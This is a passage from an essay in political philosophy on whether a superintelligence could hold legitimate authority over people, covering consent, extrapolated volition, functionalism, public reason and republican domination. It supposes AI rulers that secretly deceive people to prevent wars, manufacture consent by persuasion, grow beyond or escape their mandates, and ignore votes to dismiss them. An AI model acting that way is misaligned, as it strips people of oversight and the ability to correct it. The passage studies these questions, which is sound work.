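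People might do better if they obeyed without knowing why, as small children obey their parents. Viehoff considers a custom of following whoever has some mark, such as a title, that happens to go with expertise. He thinks the custom would decay, because office brings rewards and people would acquire the mark without the expertise. The followers wouldn't notice, and nobody else would be well placed to correct them. A superintelligence might have no interest in rewards such as admiration or gifts, which would remove one cause of decay. But if its values changed for some other reason, people accustomed to unquestioning obedience would have no way to find out, and its dominance would prevent them from correcting it.

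Viehoff admits that his argument depends on how people actually live and disagree. The argument would no longer apply if everyone could learn to recognise moral reliability. A superintelligence could persuade everyone that it was reliable, but this would satisfy Viehoff only if they would have reached a different conclusion about an unreliable one. Until people can tell the difference, his argument applies to wise and foolish rulers alike, because it rests on what their subjects can know.

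His conclusion is about whether expertise itself creates a duty to obey. He allows that if an office has authority for some other reason, it may be a good idea to fill it with someone reliable, even if most people can't tell how reliable that person is. A country could use this reasoning to justify letting a superintelligence set drug safety standards. The authority would come from the office and the institutions behind it, and the machine's expertise would only be a reason to appoint it.

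### A perfect ruler

Most of these objections concern something that a ruler might lack, such as goodness, or that its subjects might not know. They wouldn't apply to a ruler that was perfect and that everyone knew to be perfect. In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), the philosopher Mark Murphy asks whether such a being would have authority over people just by being perfect. He argues that God's existence wouldn't by itself mean that people must obey God, although believers and unbelievers commonly assume it would.

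He distinguishes two claims. The compliance thesis is that people always have decisive reason to do what God commands. The authority thesis is that God has practical authority over them, so that the command itself helps to create the reason. The compliance thesis seems secure, because anyone who sincerely commands an act implies that the other person has decisive reason to do it, and a perfect being would never be insincere or mistaken. But the reason may have existed before the command. The command would then reveal the reason without creating it, as an infallible thermometer reveals a fever without causing it.

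*An Essay on Divine Authority* examines the divine perfections in turn, and its argument can be reconstructed in the same order. Omniscience would make God's statements an excellent basis for beliefs about what to do, but a reason to believe that one should act isn't a new reason to act. Moral goodness would ensure that God never commanded anything wrong, but even a wholly good neighbour has no right to give the rest of the street orders. Omnipotence would allow God to give people new reasons by changing their circumstances, for example by attaching a punishment to an act, but a robber with a pistol can do the same without having any authority. None of these perfections, then, makes God's word a reason in its own right.

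Murphy concludes that God's authority is contingent. People have decisive reason to place themselves under God's rule, but they are under it only insofar as they have chosen to let God's decisions replace their own. Someone who refuses makes a serious mistake, and at times Murphy suggests that the refusal would be morally wrong as well as irrational. But refusing still isn't disobeying an authority, just as foolishly turning down a job isn't disobeying the employer.

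A follower of Raz would reply to Murphy that authority doesn't require a choice to submit. Suppose God tells a ship's captain to stay in port because of a storm that no human could foresee. The captain already has a duty not to risk his crew's lives, and he can fulfil it only by obeying. That meets the normal justification thesis, so he ought to obey whether or not he has submitted to God. Murphy could answer that the captain's reason to stay in port is the storm, and that the command merely reveals this reason. An anonymous note that the captain knew to be reliable would have done just as well.

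The reply is stronger where nothing was settled before the command. If it makes no difference whether people drive on the left or the right, they have no reason to choose the left until someone in authority tells them to. Even then, one could say that each driver's reason is that the others will now drive on the left, and a well-publicised coin toss could have had the same result. This answer is plausible, but Raz considers the ability to secure coordination a major source of any government's legitimacy. Using the answer against God's authority may therefore also weaken the authority of an ordinary ministry of transport.

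A superintelligence would have a weaker claim to authority than a perfect God. It might be extremely intelligent without being good, and it couldn't appeal to having created people, since people would have created it. If Murphy is right, no improvement in its judgment could by itself put people under its authority. If Raz is right, an improvement could, but only on matters where people do better by obeying and don't need to decide for themselves, and perhaps only if they can tell this is so.

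Under Raz's test, the open ruler could have authority over some people on some matters, provided it based its directives on their reasons rather than its own convenience. The hidden guardian issues no directives and the universal adviser only recommends, so neither exercises this kind of authority, however good its judgment. The indifferent power doesn't consider people's reasons at all, so its intelligence gives it no right to move them.

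## Authority that must come from the governed

If authority comes from good judgment, a superintelligence could gain authority over people who never agreed to its rule and would have voted against it. Many political philosophers think this leaves out the people themselves. In their theories, a ruler's right to rule depends on whether the people agreed, would have agreed, urgently need the ruler, could accept its reasons, or had an equal say. A dominant superintelligence is a difficult case for most of these theories because it could influence what people agree to and might have reasons they cannot understand.

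### Consent

Locke wrote in the *Second Treatise of Government* that people are naturally "free, equal, and independent", so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. He thought nothing more evident than the equality of "creatures of the same species and rank". A superintelligence would not belong to our species and might not share our rank, so Locke's argument may not cover it. But that wouldn't give it a right to rule without consent, which would need a separate argument. Two modern consent theorists, A. John Simmons and Leslie Green, don't rely on rank. They hold that every person has a right not to have others impose duties on her, and that only she can waive it. On their view, a superintelligence would need her consent just as a human ruler would.

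Consent works much like a promise, except that it also gives the ruler the power to create further duties. Since hardly anyone has consented to a state, Simmons concludes that existing states are not legitimate. On this view, a superintelligence that took power and ruled openly would lack legitimacy for the same reason France and Brazil do, but it could remedy this more easily. No state has ever explained its terms to each of its citizens and recorded their answers. A superintelligence could do this with everyone on Earth within hours, and could set aside land for those who refused.

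Locke hoped to avoid this difficulty with the idea of tacit consent. When the chairman of a board proposes a date for the next meeting and asks for objections, silence counts as agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons accepts such cases only if everyone understands that silence means consent, it is clear when and how to object, consenting is not difficult, and dissent does not have overly harmful consequences. Some philosophers argue that living in a country is tacit consent of this kind, because a resident who benefits from its laws must know that others expect her to obey them.

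Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea. Staying aboard does not show that the man consents to that rule. Under a ruler of the whole Earth, people would have nowhere else to go.

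Hume's argument is not conclusive, because people often bind themselves to avoid something terrible. For example, they buy health insurance, and soldiers promise to stop fighting in return for their lives. But the policyholder and the soldier each agree at a definite moment, which Hume's passenger never does. The examples therefore show that a frightened person's promise to a superintelligence might bind her, but not that staying on Earth is a promise.

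Lea Brilmayer, a legal scholar, adds that the chairman's method works only because he is the chairman. If a window washer proposed the same date, the board's silence would not count as consent. A superintelligence that announced its rule and gave the world a week to object would be in the window washer's position. One answer is that where nobody yet has authority, anyone may make a proposal. A persuasive speaker could then found a government by inviting people to object without fear. But this answer does not fit a superintelligence, because the world would already be full of governments and people would have good reason to be afraid.

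### Consent that the ruler can produce

Hume thought that rulers originally needed consent because people are so nearly equal in strength and, before education, in mental powers that nobody could have subjected a multitude without its agreement. The first chieftains "ruled more by persuasion than command", and Hume doubted that a society had civil government until its chieftain could force the disobedient to comply. A dominant superintelligence could skip the stage of persuasion. It could probably still get people's consent if it wanted to, since AI is already more persuasive in writing than champion debaters.

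Suppose a superintelligence talks to everyone for an hour and 99% agree to its rule. If it lied to them, their agreement is worthless, like a patient's consent to an operation for a disease the surgeon made up. If it told them the truth and answered their questions, their agreement looks valid, unless it could have won the same 99% for much worse terms by choosing different truths to tell. In that case, people's answers depended on its goal and hardly at all on the terms it offered.

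A consent theorist could reply that consent is a person's decision about her own life, not evidence that the terms are good, and that she can bind herself foolishly. This is right, but the decision has to be hers. If the machine could have got her to say either yes or no, the decision looks more like the machine's.

Consent would therefore be worth most if people gave it before the system became dominant, while they could still refuse and had advisers other than the system. Rost mentions researchers who argue that building a superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition. Even a fair vote in advance would lose force over time. Hume remarked that if human generations replaced one another all at once, as silkworms do, each could choose its own government. Since they overlap, children are born under arrangements that others have made. A ruler that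 never died would eventually outlive everyone who had agreed to its rule.

It would also be hard to tell later whether people accepted it. Hume imagined a usurper who keeps such good order for a dozen years that nobody murmurs against him. When the lawful prince returns with a foreign army, the people welcome him with joy, which shows how reluctantly they had obeyed the usurper. No prince could return to overthrow a dominant superintelligence, so nobody could learn in this way whether people's silence had meant acceptance.

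### What people would want if they knew more

A ruler who lacks people's consent might claim that they would consent if they understood the situation. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) develops an idea of this kind for AI. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew the facts.

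Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to all humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky later set stronger conditions in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, under which people would know everything the AI knew, consider every argument as fast as it could, and know themselves perfectly.

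The 2004 proposal is more cautious than it may sound. It measures agreement by how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as by how many people share them, so a clear, strong wish of 10% of people could cancel a weak, muddled wish of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular outcome. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

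Yudkowsky offered this as an answer to what a superintelligence should do, not as a theory of its right to rule. As a theory of authority, it would face the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that hypothetical contracts are not contracts at all. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because she would probably agree, but not on a conscious patient who refuses, however sure he is that she would agree if she had been to medical school.

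Yudkowsky accepts this among human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky holds this because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives for those people's own good. An AI might have neither fault, and he thinks different precautions apply to it. He points out that if Fred ordered a genie to stop arguing and grant a wish that would kill him, the genie would not be helping him by obeying.

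That is a good reason for the genie to refuse the wish, but governing Fred goes much further than refusing to help him. The exemption for AI works only if the politician's only faults are that he predicts badly and meddles. If Fred's protest counts because the life is his own, even a ruler that predicts him perfectly has to listen to it. This matters most for what Yudkowsky calls long-distance volitions, which a person's present self could not understand.

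Humanity may also have no common will for an AI to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to picture AI as discovering a hidden goal of humanity. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept one another's arguments and agree to stop imposing their moralities, which assumes a great deal. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also lists, as one of the proposal's main problems, that human values may not converge, and reports that Yudkowsky considered his text obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Under the proposal, though, the AI would do less where people's wishes diverged, leaving their options open instead of choosing for them.

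*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations, warns that if the only standard is what idealised people would want, an AI may deceive real people whenever it concludes that the idealised ones would approve. The paper would require honesty regardless. The hidden guardian could excuse its secrecy this way, by claiming that wiser people would want someone to prevent wars and would prefer not to know about it. But wiser people might want to run their own affairs, even rather badly, and a guardian that followed their extrapolated volition would then have to stop.

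### Ends too urgent to wait for agreement

Consent theory allows people to refuse a perfectly just state out of spite, or because they hope to enjoy its benefits for free. Functionalists think that some ends are too urgent to depend on such people's consent. For Kant, a state has authority because it secures the property and contract rights that freedom requires. Christopher Wellman bases authority on rescuing people from the dangers of life without a state, and Allen Buchanan bases it on a minimally just system of cooperation. A ruler that governed openly, kept the peace and protected everyone's rights would have a stronger claim to authority under these theories than under any other in this section.

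A superintelligence would still have to show that its rule was necessary for those ends. If Denmark already protects its people's rights, a superintelligence can't justify taking over the Danish courts by offering to protect the same rights. It would have a better case in a country at civil war, or for a task that no state can manage alone, such as preventing nuclear war. Some functionalists ask only whether a ruler is the best means to the end, and a superintelligence could claim far more authority under that standard.

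Simmons objects that functionalism would justify annexing well-run countries. Suppose Sweden annexed Norway, respected every Norwegian's rights and kept the hospitals running. Sweden would be securing all the urgent ends, but few people would think it had a right to rule Norway. Functionalists answer that we react this way because we know real annexations bring violence and injustice. That may explain part of the reaction, but the Norwegians would presumably still object if they were certain that Sweden would behave well, and they could object to a benevolent machine in the same way.

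Anna Stilz thinks functionalism overlooks people's interest in having political institutions that reflect their own judgments and priorities. Without such institutions, large parts of life can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp. A state therefore needs its people to affirm their membership of the political community and accept its basic procedures and values, though it does not need their consent. Norwegians affirm Norway's institutions, so Sweden would wrong them by replacing those institutions with equally just ones. On this view, a superintelligence that kept existing parliaments would have a better claim to authority than one that imposed its own legal code.

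Stilz also allows a state to override people who reject the requirements of basic justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could make her view very similar to functionalism. If people may reasonably withhold their affirmation only when the functionalist case for a ruler is already weak, their affirmation matters little except in choosing between equally just rulers. It would then give people little protection from a superintelligence, because a superintelligence and a human government might seldom be equally just.

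Functionalists also have to explain why anyone must obey. Simmons notes that Amnesty International does a great deal for human rights but can't demand dues from people who never joined. The usual answer is that a state also determines what people owe one another by settling who owns what, so they can't treat their neighbours justly without following its rules. The open ruler's property law could determine these obligations just as well as Portugal's does.

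A harder problem is that one person's disobedience hardly ever affects whether a state can do its job. Wellman answers that citizens share the work of keeping order by obeying the law, and that anyone who benefits must do her part. Nozick rejected such arguments, saying that neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker can't oblige everyone who enjoys the programme to take a turn. Functionalists reply that peace, unlike the programme, is a necessity for everybody.

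A superintelligence would also upset Wellman's argument. If it could keep the peace with its own machines whatever people did, there would be no chore for them to share. Someone who dodged its taxes would leave no extra work for his neighbours. He would still have to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, because other drivers depend on it. But functionalism could more easily justify such a ruler's liberty to issue and enforce rules than a general duty of its subjects to obey them.

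### Reasons that everyone could accept

John Rawls wanted to respect people's opinions without giving each person a veto. He held that political power is legitimate only if rulers exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, and only if they can justify it by public reasons, which citizens can assess. A superintelligence could easily adopt a liberal constitution, but it might find it harder to explain its actions under that constitution in terms citizens could assess.

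Rost separates two obstacles to legitimacy, opacity and incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people lack the tools to see how it reasons, and engineers may be able to fix that. Its reasoning is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with complete access. A judge's 200-page opinion may be exhausting, but a diligent reader can follow it because she has the same kind of mind as the judge. Rost thinks only incomprehensibility is a lasting obstacle. He expects it to be normal for a superintelligence, since a system limited to reasoning people could follow would lose the advantage that made it worth having.

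This seems hasty, because an answer is often much harder to find than to check. A difficult sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A superintelligence might likewise find a peace treaty by methods no diplomat could follow, then show each side in plain language what it would gain. Public reason concerns the justification a ruler can offer, and human judges don't have to explain how an argument first occurred to them. Rost's point is stronger for decisions that depend on forecasts. If the machine banned a chemical because it predicted harm sixty years later, people might have no way to check the reason.

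Rawls's theory has trouble with human governments too. Christiano argues that a strict standard for "reasonable" excludes many people who disagree, while a loose one includes people who won't agree on basic principles. For example, some citizens believe justice means giving people what they deserve, and others reject this. Whichever view the constitution is based on, some people have to live under principles they think are unjust. A superintelligence might find more common ground than human politicians have, but it couldn't remove the disagreement without changing people's minds.

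Gerald Gaus requires less agreement. People may accept the same rules for different reasons, as long as each of them prefers the rules to some baseline. This standard might suit a superintelligence, since it could search for laws that a monk, a socialist and a property developer would each prefer on their own terms. Whether it succeeded would depend largely on the baseline. Almost any laws are better than none, but people may not prefer the machine's laws to those they already have.

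### An equal say

Christiano's own theory begins from the fact that people disagree about justice but have to live under common laws. He thinks the fair way to settle their disagreements is to give everyone an equal say. Someone who then disobeys the law because he dislikes the result puts his own judgment above everyone else's. Citizens owe obedience to a democratic assembly because they owe one another equal respect. A person who disobeyed a superintelligence would not disrespect her fellow citizens in this way, because they would have had no part in making its laws.

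Christiano holds that equality includes having one's judgment count, and that people must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals. One could object that a machine ruler would make people more equal than any democracy has, because no human being would rule another and the rich would have no more influence than the poor. The inmates of a prison with a scrupulously fair governor are equals in this sense too, but their judgment does not count in how the prison is run.

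The machine could also ask everyone's opinion, weigh the answers equally and carry out the result. It would then resemble the executive branch of a democracy, which on this theory has authority because it serves the assembly's decisions. The people would rule through it as long as it kept doing what they decided.

Lazar argues that power over people is open to objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even if whoever holds it does good. Sometimes the good outweighs these objections, as it may in an emergency. To answer them fully, a ruler must use power for justified ends, follow procedures that limit that power and let people challenge it, and have the authority to make the decisions.

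An open ruler that ended poverty might satisfy the standard for ends. If it also published its rules, gave reasons and heard appeals, it would go some way towards satisfying the standard for procedures. But it would still have no authority, which Lazar thinks has to come from the community being ruled, through democratic procedures. In his words, "Benevolent, procedurally legitimate authoritarianism remains authoritarian". His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Facebook decided on its own to create it. He adds that people would have to ask about authority even if algorithms governed alone, with no living designer to hold responsible.

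A dominant ruler would also struggle to meet procedural requirements. Lazar thinks people need reasonable opportunities to resist power when formal limits fail, partly because people give a ruler some minimal endorsement when they could resist but choose not to. A dominant superintelligence might allow protests and strikes, but people could resist only as far as it let them. If they had no means of resisting, their failure to resist would not count as endorsement.

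A worldwide referendum could give a superintelligence some of the authority it lacks. But *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that somebody must first choose the voting procedure, and that the result is no better justified than that choice. The paper also argues that a vote may settle too little to regulate an AI system effectively. Whoever filled in the rest would again be imposing values that people had not chosen.

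*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that the public write the principles itself. Each jurisdiction would draft an AI constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and developers would have to use it in training every leading model that operates there. The public would have a much better claim to authorship than it does when a company writes the principles. The proposal does less to explain particular decisions, which may remain inscrutable even if everyone can read the constitution. It also helps only while people can make sure that the system follows what they wrote.

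Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Social media let far more people publish their opinions, but the public still asked why a handful of companies should make the rules. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful, which is closer to Weber's usage than to Lazar's. The warning therefore applies best to systems that need public cooperation, since a dominant superintelligence could ignore such a crisis or persuade people that its power is rightful.

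### Rost's test of a limited ruler

A cautious supporter of machine government might suggest giving a superintelligence one limited job and keeping the right to dismiss it. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, examines such a system, with a defined task such as checking that countries keep their treaties. Human governments retain all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

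Rost thinks theories of government presuppose a rough equality of mind, which he calls cognitive comparability. Rawls's theory, for example, requires citizens who can follow a justification. To see what happens without this equality, Rost applies each of his six standards to a human institution and then all six to the superintelligence.

| Standard | Human example | Problem for a superintelligence | Kind of failure |
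|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A Wisconsin court let judges consult a secret risk score when sentencing, but required warnings about it | People could not follow its reasons | Structural: needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central bankers publish minutes, testify to legislatures and can lose their posts | Overseers could not judge its explanations, and it might evade penalties | Contingent on technology |
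| Corrigibility | Cincinnatus resigned as Roman dictator when the crisis was over, after sixteen days | It would have to accept limits that it could escape | Contingent on technology |
| Non-domination | Courts, member states and the European Parliament check the European Commission | Its uncontrolled power would come from its ability, which no reform could remove | Structural: needs new theory |
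| Subsidiarity | Twelve national parliaments objected to a European proposal in 2012, and the Commission withdrew it | It could do nearly every task better, so its job would tend to grow | Structural: better design may help |
| Resilience | Governments added financial safeguards after the crash of 2008 | Too much would depend on a single system | Structural: better design may help |

Rost calls four of the failures structural because they would persist however people set up the arrangement. Good intentions alone could cause the failure of subsidiarity. Legislatures that admired the system's work would give it more to do. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, it might exceed its mandate successfully, and people would approve afterwards. Since most problems affect others, it could always find a reason to extend its task. Rost suggests that independent reviewers could enforce the limits, and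 that several superintelligences could check one another, though then no single one would be dominant.

He also finds that some of the safeguards would fail together. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning while its governor still answers to a legislature that can replace him, so one weak check leaves the others working. Under a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all fail if human overseers couldn't evaluate what it was doing.

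Rost considers the objection that his argument is circular. He takes his standards from democratic and republican theory, which already assumes that people should be able to understand and contest their rulers, so a being defined as far beyond human understanding seems bound to fail. Rost answers that the standards give mixed results for human institutions, whereas a rigged test would fail them all. This is not very convincing, because a test can give mixed results for human institutions and still guarantee that a superintelligence fails.

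His other answer is better. He accepts that the standards contain these commitments, and argues that applying them to a superintelligence exposes an assumption that political theorists had never needed to state, so the result is informative about the theories even if it was predictable. His answer also means that someone who doesn't share the commitments need not accept the verdict. A functionalist might care much more about peace than about whether anyone could follow the ruler's reasoning. Rost allows that a more permissive framework might judge a ruler purely by outcomes, but he leaves open whether anyone could build such a framework without giving up something central to democracy.

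The open ruler's claim to authority is strongest under functionalism. It could meet the other tests only if people authorised it freely and kept the means to correct it, which its dominance rules out. The hidden guardian cannot have consent or public justification while it stays hidden, though a functionalist might excuse it for blocking wars. The indifferent power fails every test. The universal adviser is closest to Hume's chieftain, who ruled by persuasion, but people's agreement gives the adviser little authority if the adviser produced that agreement.

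## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would still dominate

A superintelligence with no right to rule might still be kind, and might let people do almost anything they liked. Republican political theory, which goes back to ancient Rome, holds that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. This implies that people under such a superintelligence would be unfree, even if nothing stopped them from marrying, working and arguing as they chose.

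### The kindly master

In Plautus's comedy *Mostellaria*, the slave Tranio carouses with his master's son while the master is abroad for three years. When the master comes home, he threatens to burn Tranio alive and then forgives him. A republican would say that Tranio was never free, even while he did as he pleased, because his pleasures depended on his master's absence or good mood.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, sets out the modern version of this idea, which he has done more than anyone to develop. One agent dominates another person's choice if three conditions hold:

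- The agent has the power to interfere in the choice, and knows it.
- What it could do counts as interference, which means removing an option, changing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things.
- It could do this more or less at will, because the person affected has no control over how it uses the power.

An employer who could sack his staff for criticising the government may let them say what they like at election time. They still speak only with his permission, so Pettit says they have latitude but not liberty.

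Pettit is mainly concerned with what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a society, such as where to live and what to say. He considers people free if these choices are protected equally and well enough for them to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test.

A state interferes with people far more than a kindly master does, through taxes, speed limits and planning laws, but it need not dominate them if they control it together. This requires that the state have no power to stop them leaving. They also need general laws and independent courts to stop it singling people out, and elections and public protest to stop it making whatever general laws it likes. If all this works, a woman who finds a prison being built behind her house has good reason to think that she was unlucky, and that the decision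 didn't depend on any official's hostility towards her.

In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit uses the American colonies to illustrate the difference. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in 1766 but declared at the same time that it had the right to tax the colonists as it wished. The colonists no longer had to pay the tax, but they complained that they still had a master.

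### Power that is seldom used

People under the hidden guardian would have a kindly master without knowing it. When the guardian stops a war and makes the failure look like a technical fault, it removes an option and misrepresents what happened, so it interferes on Pettit's definition. It could stop a wedding or a newspaper as easily as a missile, and nobody could prevent it, even though most people would never notice any effect on their own choices. Its subjects would feel no fear, but the eyeball test depends on whether they have good reason for fear, and Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it. If someone learns years later that another person could have interfered with her at any time, she learns that she was less free than she thought.

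The universal adviser interferes with its clients when it leaves an option off a form, but not when it gives honest advice, because they then keep all their options and know what they are. Even if it stopped designing forms and never misled anyone, it would still dominate people, because it could overpower them whenever it chose.

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers took control, "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be like pets even if the superintelligence were kind, and would have a strong incentive to pander to it. He thinks it would not be enough for the superintelligence to ask people what they want before it acts, because they could not stop it if it refused to listen, whereas citizens can stop a government that does so, in the last resort by overthrowing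 it. Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt the research.

Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions. If a prison governor can punish inmates as he pleases, a parliament can send inspectors, give the inmates a right of appeal, or replace him. These reforms work because his power comes from his post. A dominant superintelligence's power would come from its abilities, which it would keep whatever post it held. As Rost puts it, the republican prescription then "loses its target". A parliament could vote to dismiss the machine, but the vote would take effect only if the machine complied.

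*Digital Domination* (2025) applies republican liberty to AI, and describes free people as having "antipower", the ability to exercise power in return over whoever governs their lives. Reform is still possible with today's AI because people can have some antipower over an AI company, which courts can fine and legislatures can regulate, but they could have none over a dominant superintelligence.

### Possible and probable interference

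Critics of republicanism reply that if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would ever be free. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, take up the philosopher Matthew Kramer's point that laws can make it less likely that someone will acquire arbitrary power over others, but cannot rule it out. A group could always seize control of even the best-run republic, so its citizens would always be unfree. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues similarly that everyone else in a society could join forces against any one member, and so, on the republican view, would dominate her.

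Pettit answers that only an existing agent that could interfere with people can dominate them. The mere possibility that such an agent will come into being does not. Strangers who might one day band together are not yet an agent, and don't know what they could do together. On this view, the possibility that someone will build a dominant superintelligence doesn't make people unfree today. They would become unfree as soon as the machine was dominant and knew it, however well it behaved. So even if Pettit's critics are right about coups and mobs, a dominant superintelligence would be a much clearer case of domination than either.

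The critics also have their own account of what is wrong with having a master. Carter and Shnayderman measure unfreedom by how probable interference would be if a person tried to do various things. A slave who avoids beatings by flattering her master is unfree on this account too, because he would probably beat her if she stopped. According to Carter and Shnayderman, liberals think it unrealistic that a master would be extremely unlikely ever to interfere, and see no reason to call his slave unfree if such a master did exist. The two accounts therefore seldom lead to different conclusions about human masters in practice, but they would about a superintelligence with reliably good values.

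Suppose a woman who criticises her ruler has a one-in-a-million chance of being punished, whether the ruler is a president restrained by courts and voters or a machine that dislikes punishing people. If freedom depends only on the probability of punishment, she is equally free under both. But if the ruler came to want her punished, her chance of punishment might rise to one in a hundred under the president, while under the machine it would rise to near certainty.

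Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that no institution can block all interference. They ask for non-interference to be as probable as possible whatever the powerful want, and by this standard the woman is much freer under the president. Their standard seems especially sensible where people can't check a ruler's character. The one-in-a-million figure for the machine is only as reliable as people's knowledge of its values, whereas the president's critic has some protection even if everyone has misjudged him.

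Lazar also focuses on the probability of interference rather than its mere possibility. He defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, and thinks that eliminating the possibility of domination is neither feasible nor desirable. He adds that the republican ideal conflates his concerns about liberty, equality and self-determination, which explain more when considered separately.

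### A machine certain to behave well

If a superintelligence were certain never to interfere wrongly, nobody would lose any liberty on Lazar's definition, because the risk of wrongful interference would be zero. Lazar could still object to it on grounds of equality and self-determination, but only Pettit would say that it made people unfree.

According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks the central complaint is against being another person's inferior, and that only an individual human being can be anyone's superior. He therefore denies that a state can be its citizens' superior, although its officials can. By this reasoning, a superintelligence couldn't make anyone inferior either, because it isn't human, though a person who gave it orders might. But Kolodny allows that subjection to an "alien power" may be objectionable in its own right, and this would be people's complaint against a superintelligence.

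Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this has to be bad. He points out that by Sparrow's reasoning a perfectly good God would dominate people too, so anyone who accepts it should hope that there is no God. He also imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. A machine that could never act against human interests would not stop the attack. Luck would prefer one that could stop it, and concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with a ruler that interferes only when interference is right. He compares this to the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents need some power to dominate their children, though he accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are.

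Luck's example is persuasive about the aliens, who have their own claim to protection, but less so about other parts of human life. A machine strong enough to stop the attack could also decide whom people marry and how they worship, even though preventing a massacre doesn't require that power. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people.

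### Limits, rivals and promises

Sparrow thinks people would stay free only if the machine *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits, and wonders whether a machine that had them would still be an agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. A harder problem is that limiting what a machine can want does not reduce its power. Pettit asks what an agent could do to people if its will turned against them, and a machine whose will could never turn would still have the power to do the same things.

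A machine that had no means of acting outside its mandate would come closer to satisfying Pettit. He uses a similar idea to explain how the people as a whole can check a government without dominating each citizen. Voters have a ready-made plan for removing a president but none for jointly persecuting a particular neighbour. A machine that could only verify treaties would be limited in a similar way. But a superintelligence is valuable largely because it can make new plans for situations nobody foresaw, and it could use the same ability to get around its limits. Rost points out that a machine unable to do so would be less capable than the case assumes, and that nobody has demonstrated a design that would keep the limits in place however capable the machine was.

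The mandate would also have to leave the machine little discretion. Pettit remarks that lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim would dominate the people on their beach, even while acting within their role. Everyone affected would also have to share control of the mandate. Otherwise, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns, the few people who controlled the machine could use it to take control of humanity.

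Several superintelligences could also check one another. To protect people's freedom, this arrangement would have to guarantee that no system could overpower the others and that they would not combine against people. People would also need a way to make one system act against another when they had a complaint, as a citizen can make a court hear her case against a ministry. Otherwise they would be safer than under a single system but would still depend on the goodwill of whichever one protected them, as a peasant does when one baron protects him from another.

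A superintelligence might instead promise to leave people alone. Britain made a similar promise in 1778, when Parliament passed an act declaring that it would no longer tax the American colonies for revenue. The act gave the colonists little security, since Parliament could repeal it. A superintelligence might keep its word more faithfully, perhaps because it valued honesty or because, as Rost suggests, it recognised that keeping people's trust helped it govern well. This could make wrongful interference very unlikely, which is all the probability view requires.

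For Pettit, the promise would leave people free only if the machine gave up the power to break it, as Ulysses gave up the power to go to the Sirens when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The machine might dismantle whatever made it impossible to resist and give people the means to stop it from rebuilding. People would then be free because the machine was no longer dominant.

### Whether only agents can dominate

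In Pettit's theory only an agent can dominate, because to be dominated is to be subject to another's will. A superintelligence that pursued its own goals would be an agent. The agent must also know that it has power over others. Suppose a woman walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate her as a group only if each of them knows that the others would back him if he told her to leave. Oddly, this means that a collection of AI systems that could together overpower humanity would dominate nobody until they realised they could, although people would be in almost as much danger before then as afterwards.

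People can also become helpless without being subject to anyone's will. Pettit mentions workers whose skills a new technology has made redundant. The technology doesn't dominate them, but it can leave them so needy that an employer can impose a contract under which he dominates them. Pettit thinks they have a complaint against the state if it fails to help them, even if nobody is to blame for their situation. Similarly, gradual disempowerment would not itself dominate anyone, but it could leave people with no defence against the companies, officials or machines that gained power from it.

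On Pettit's view, all four superintelligences dominate people. This doesn't settle which of them governs, since Rousseau's robber dominates the traveller without governing him. If freedom depends only on the probability of wrongful interference, people could be free under a reliably good open ruler, hidden guardian or universal adviser. The indifferent power would make them unfree on either view, because it moves them whenever they are in its way.

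## How domestic law treats non-human officials and private rulers

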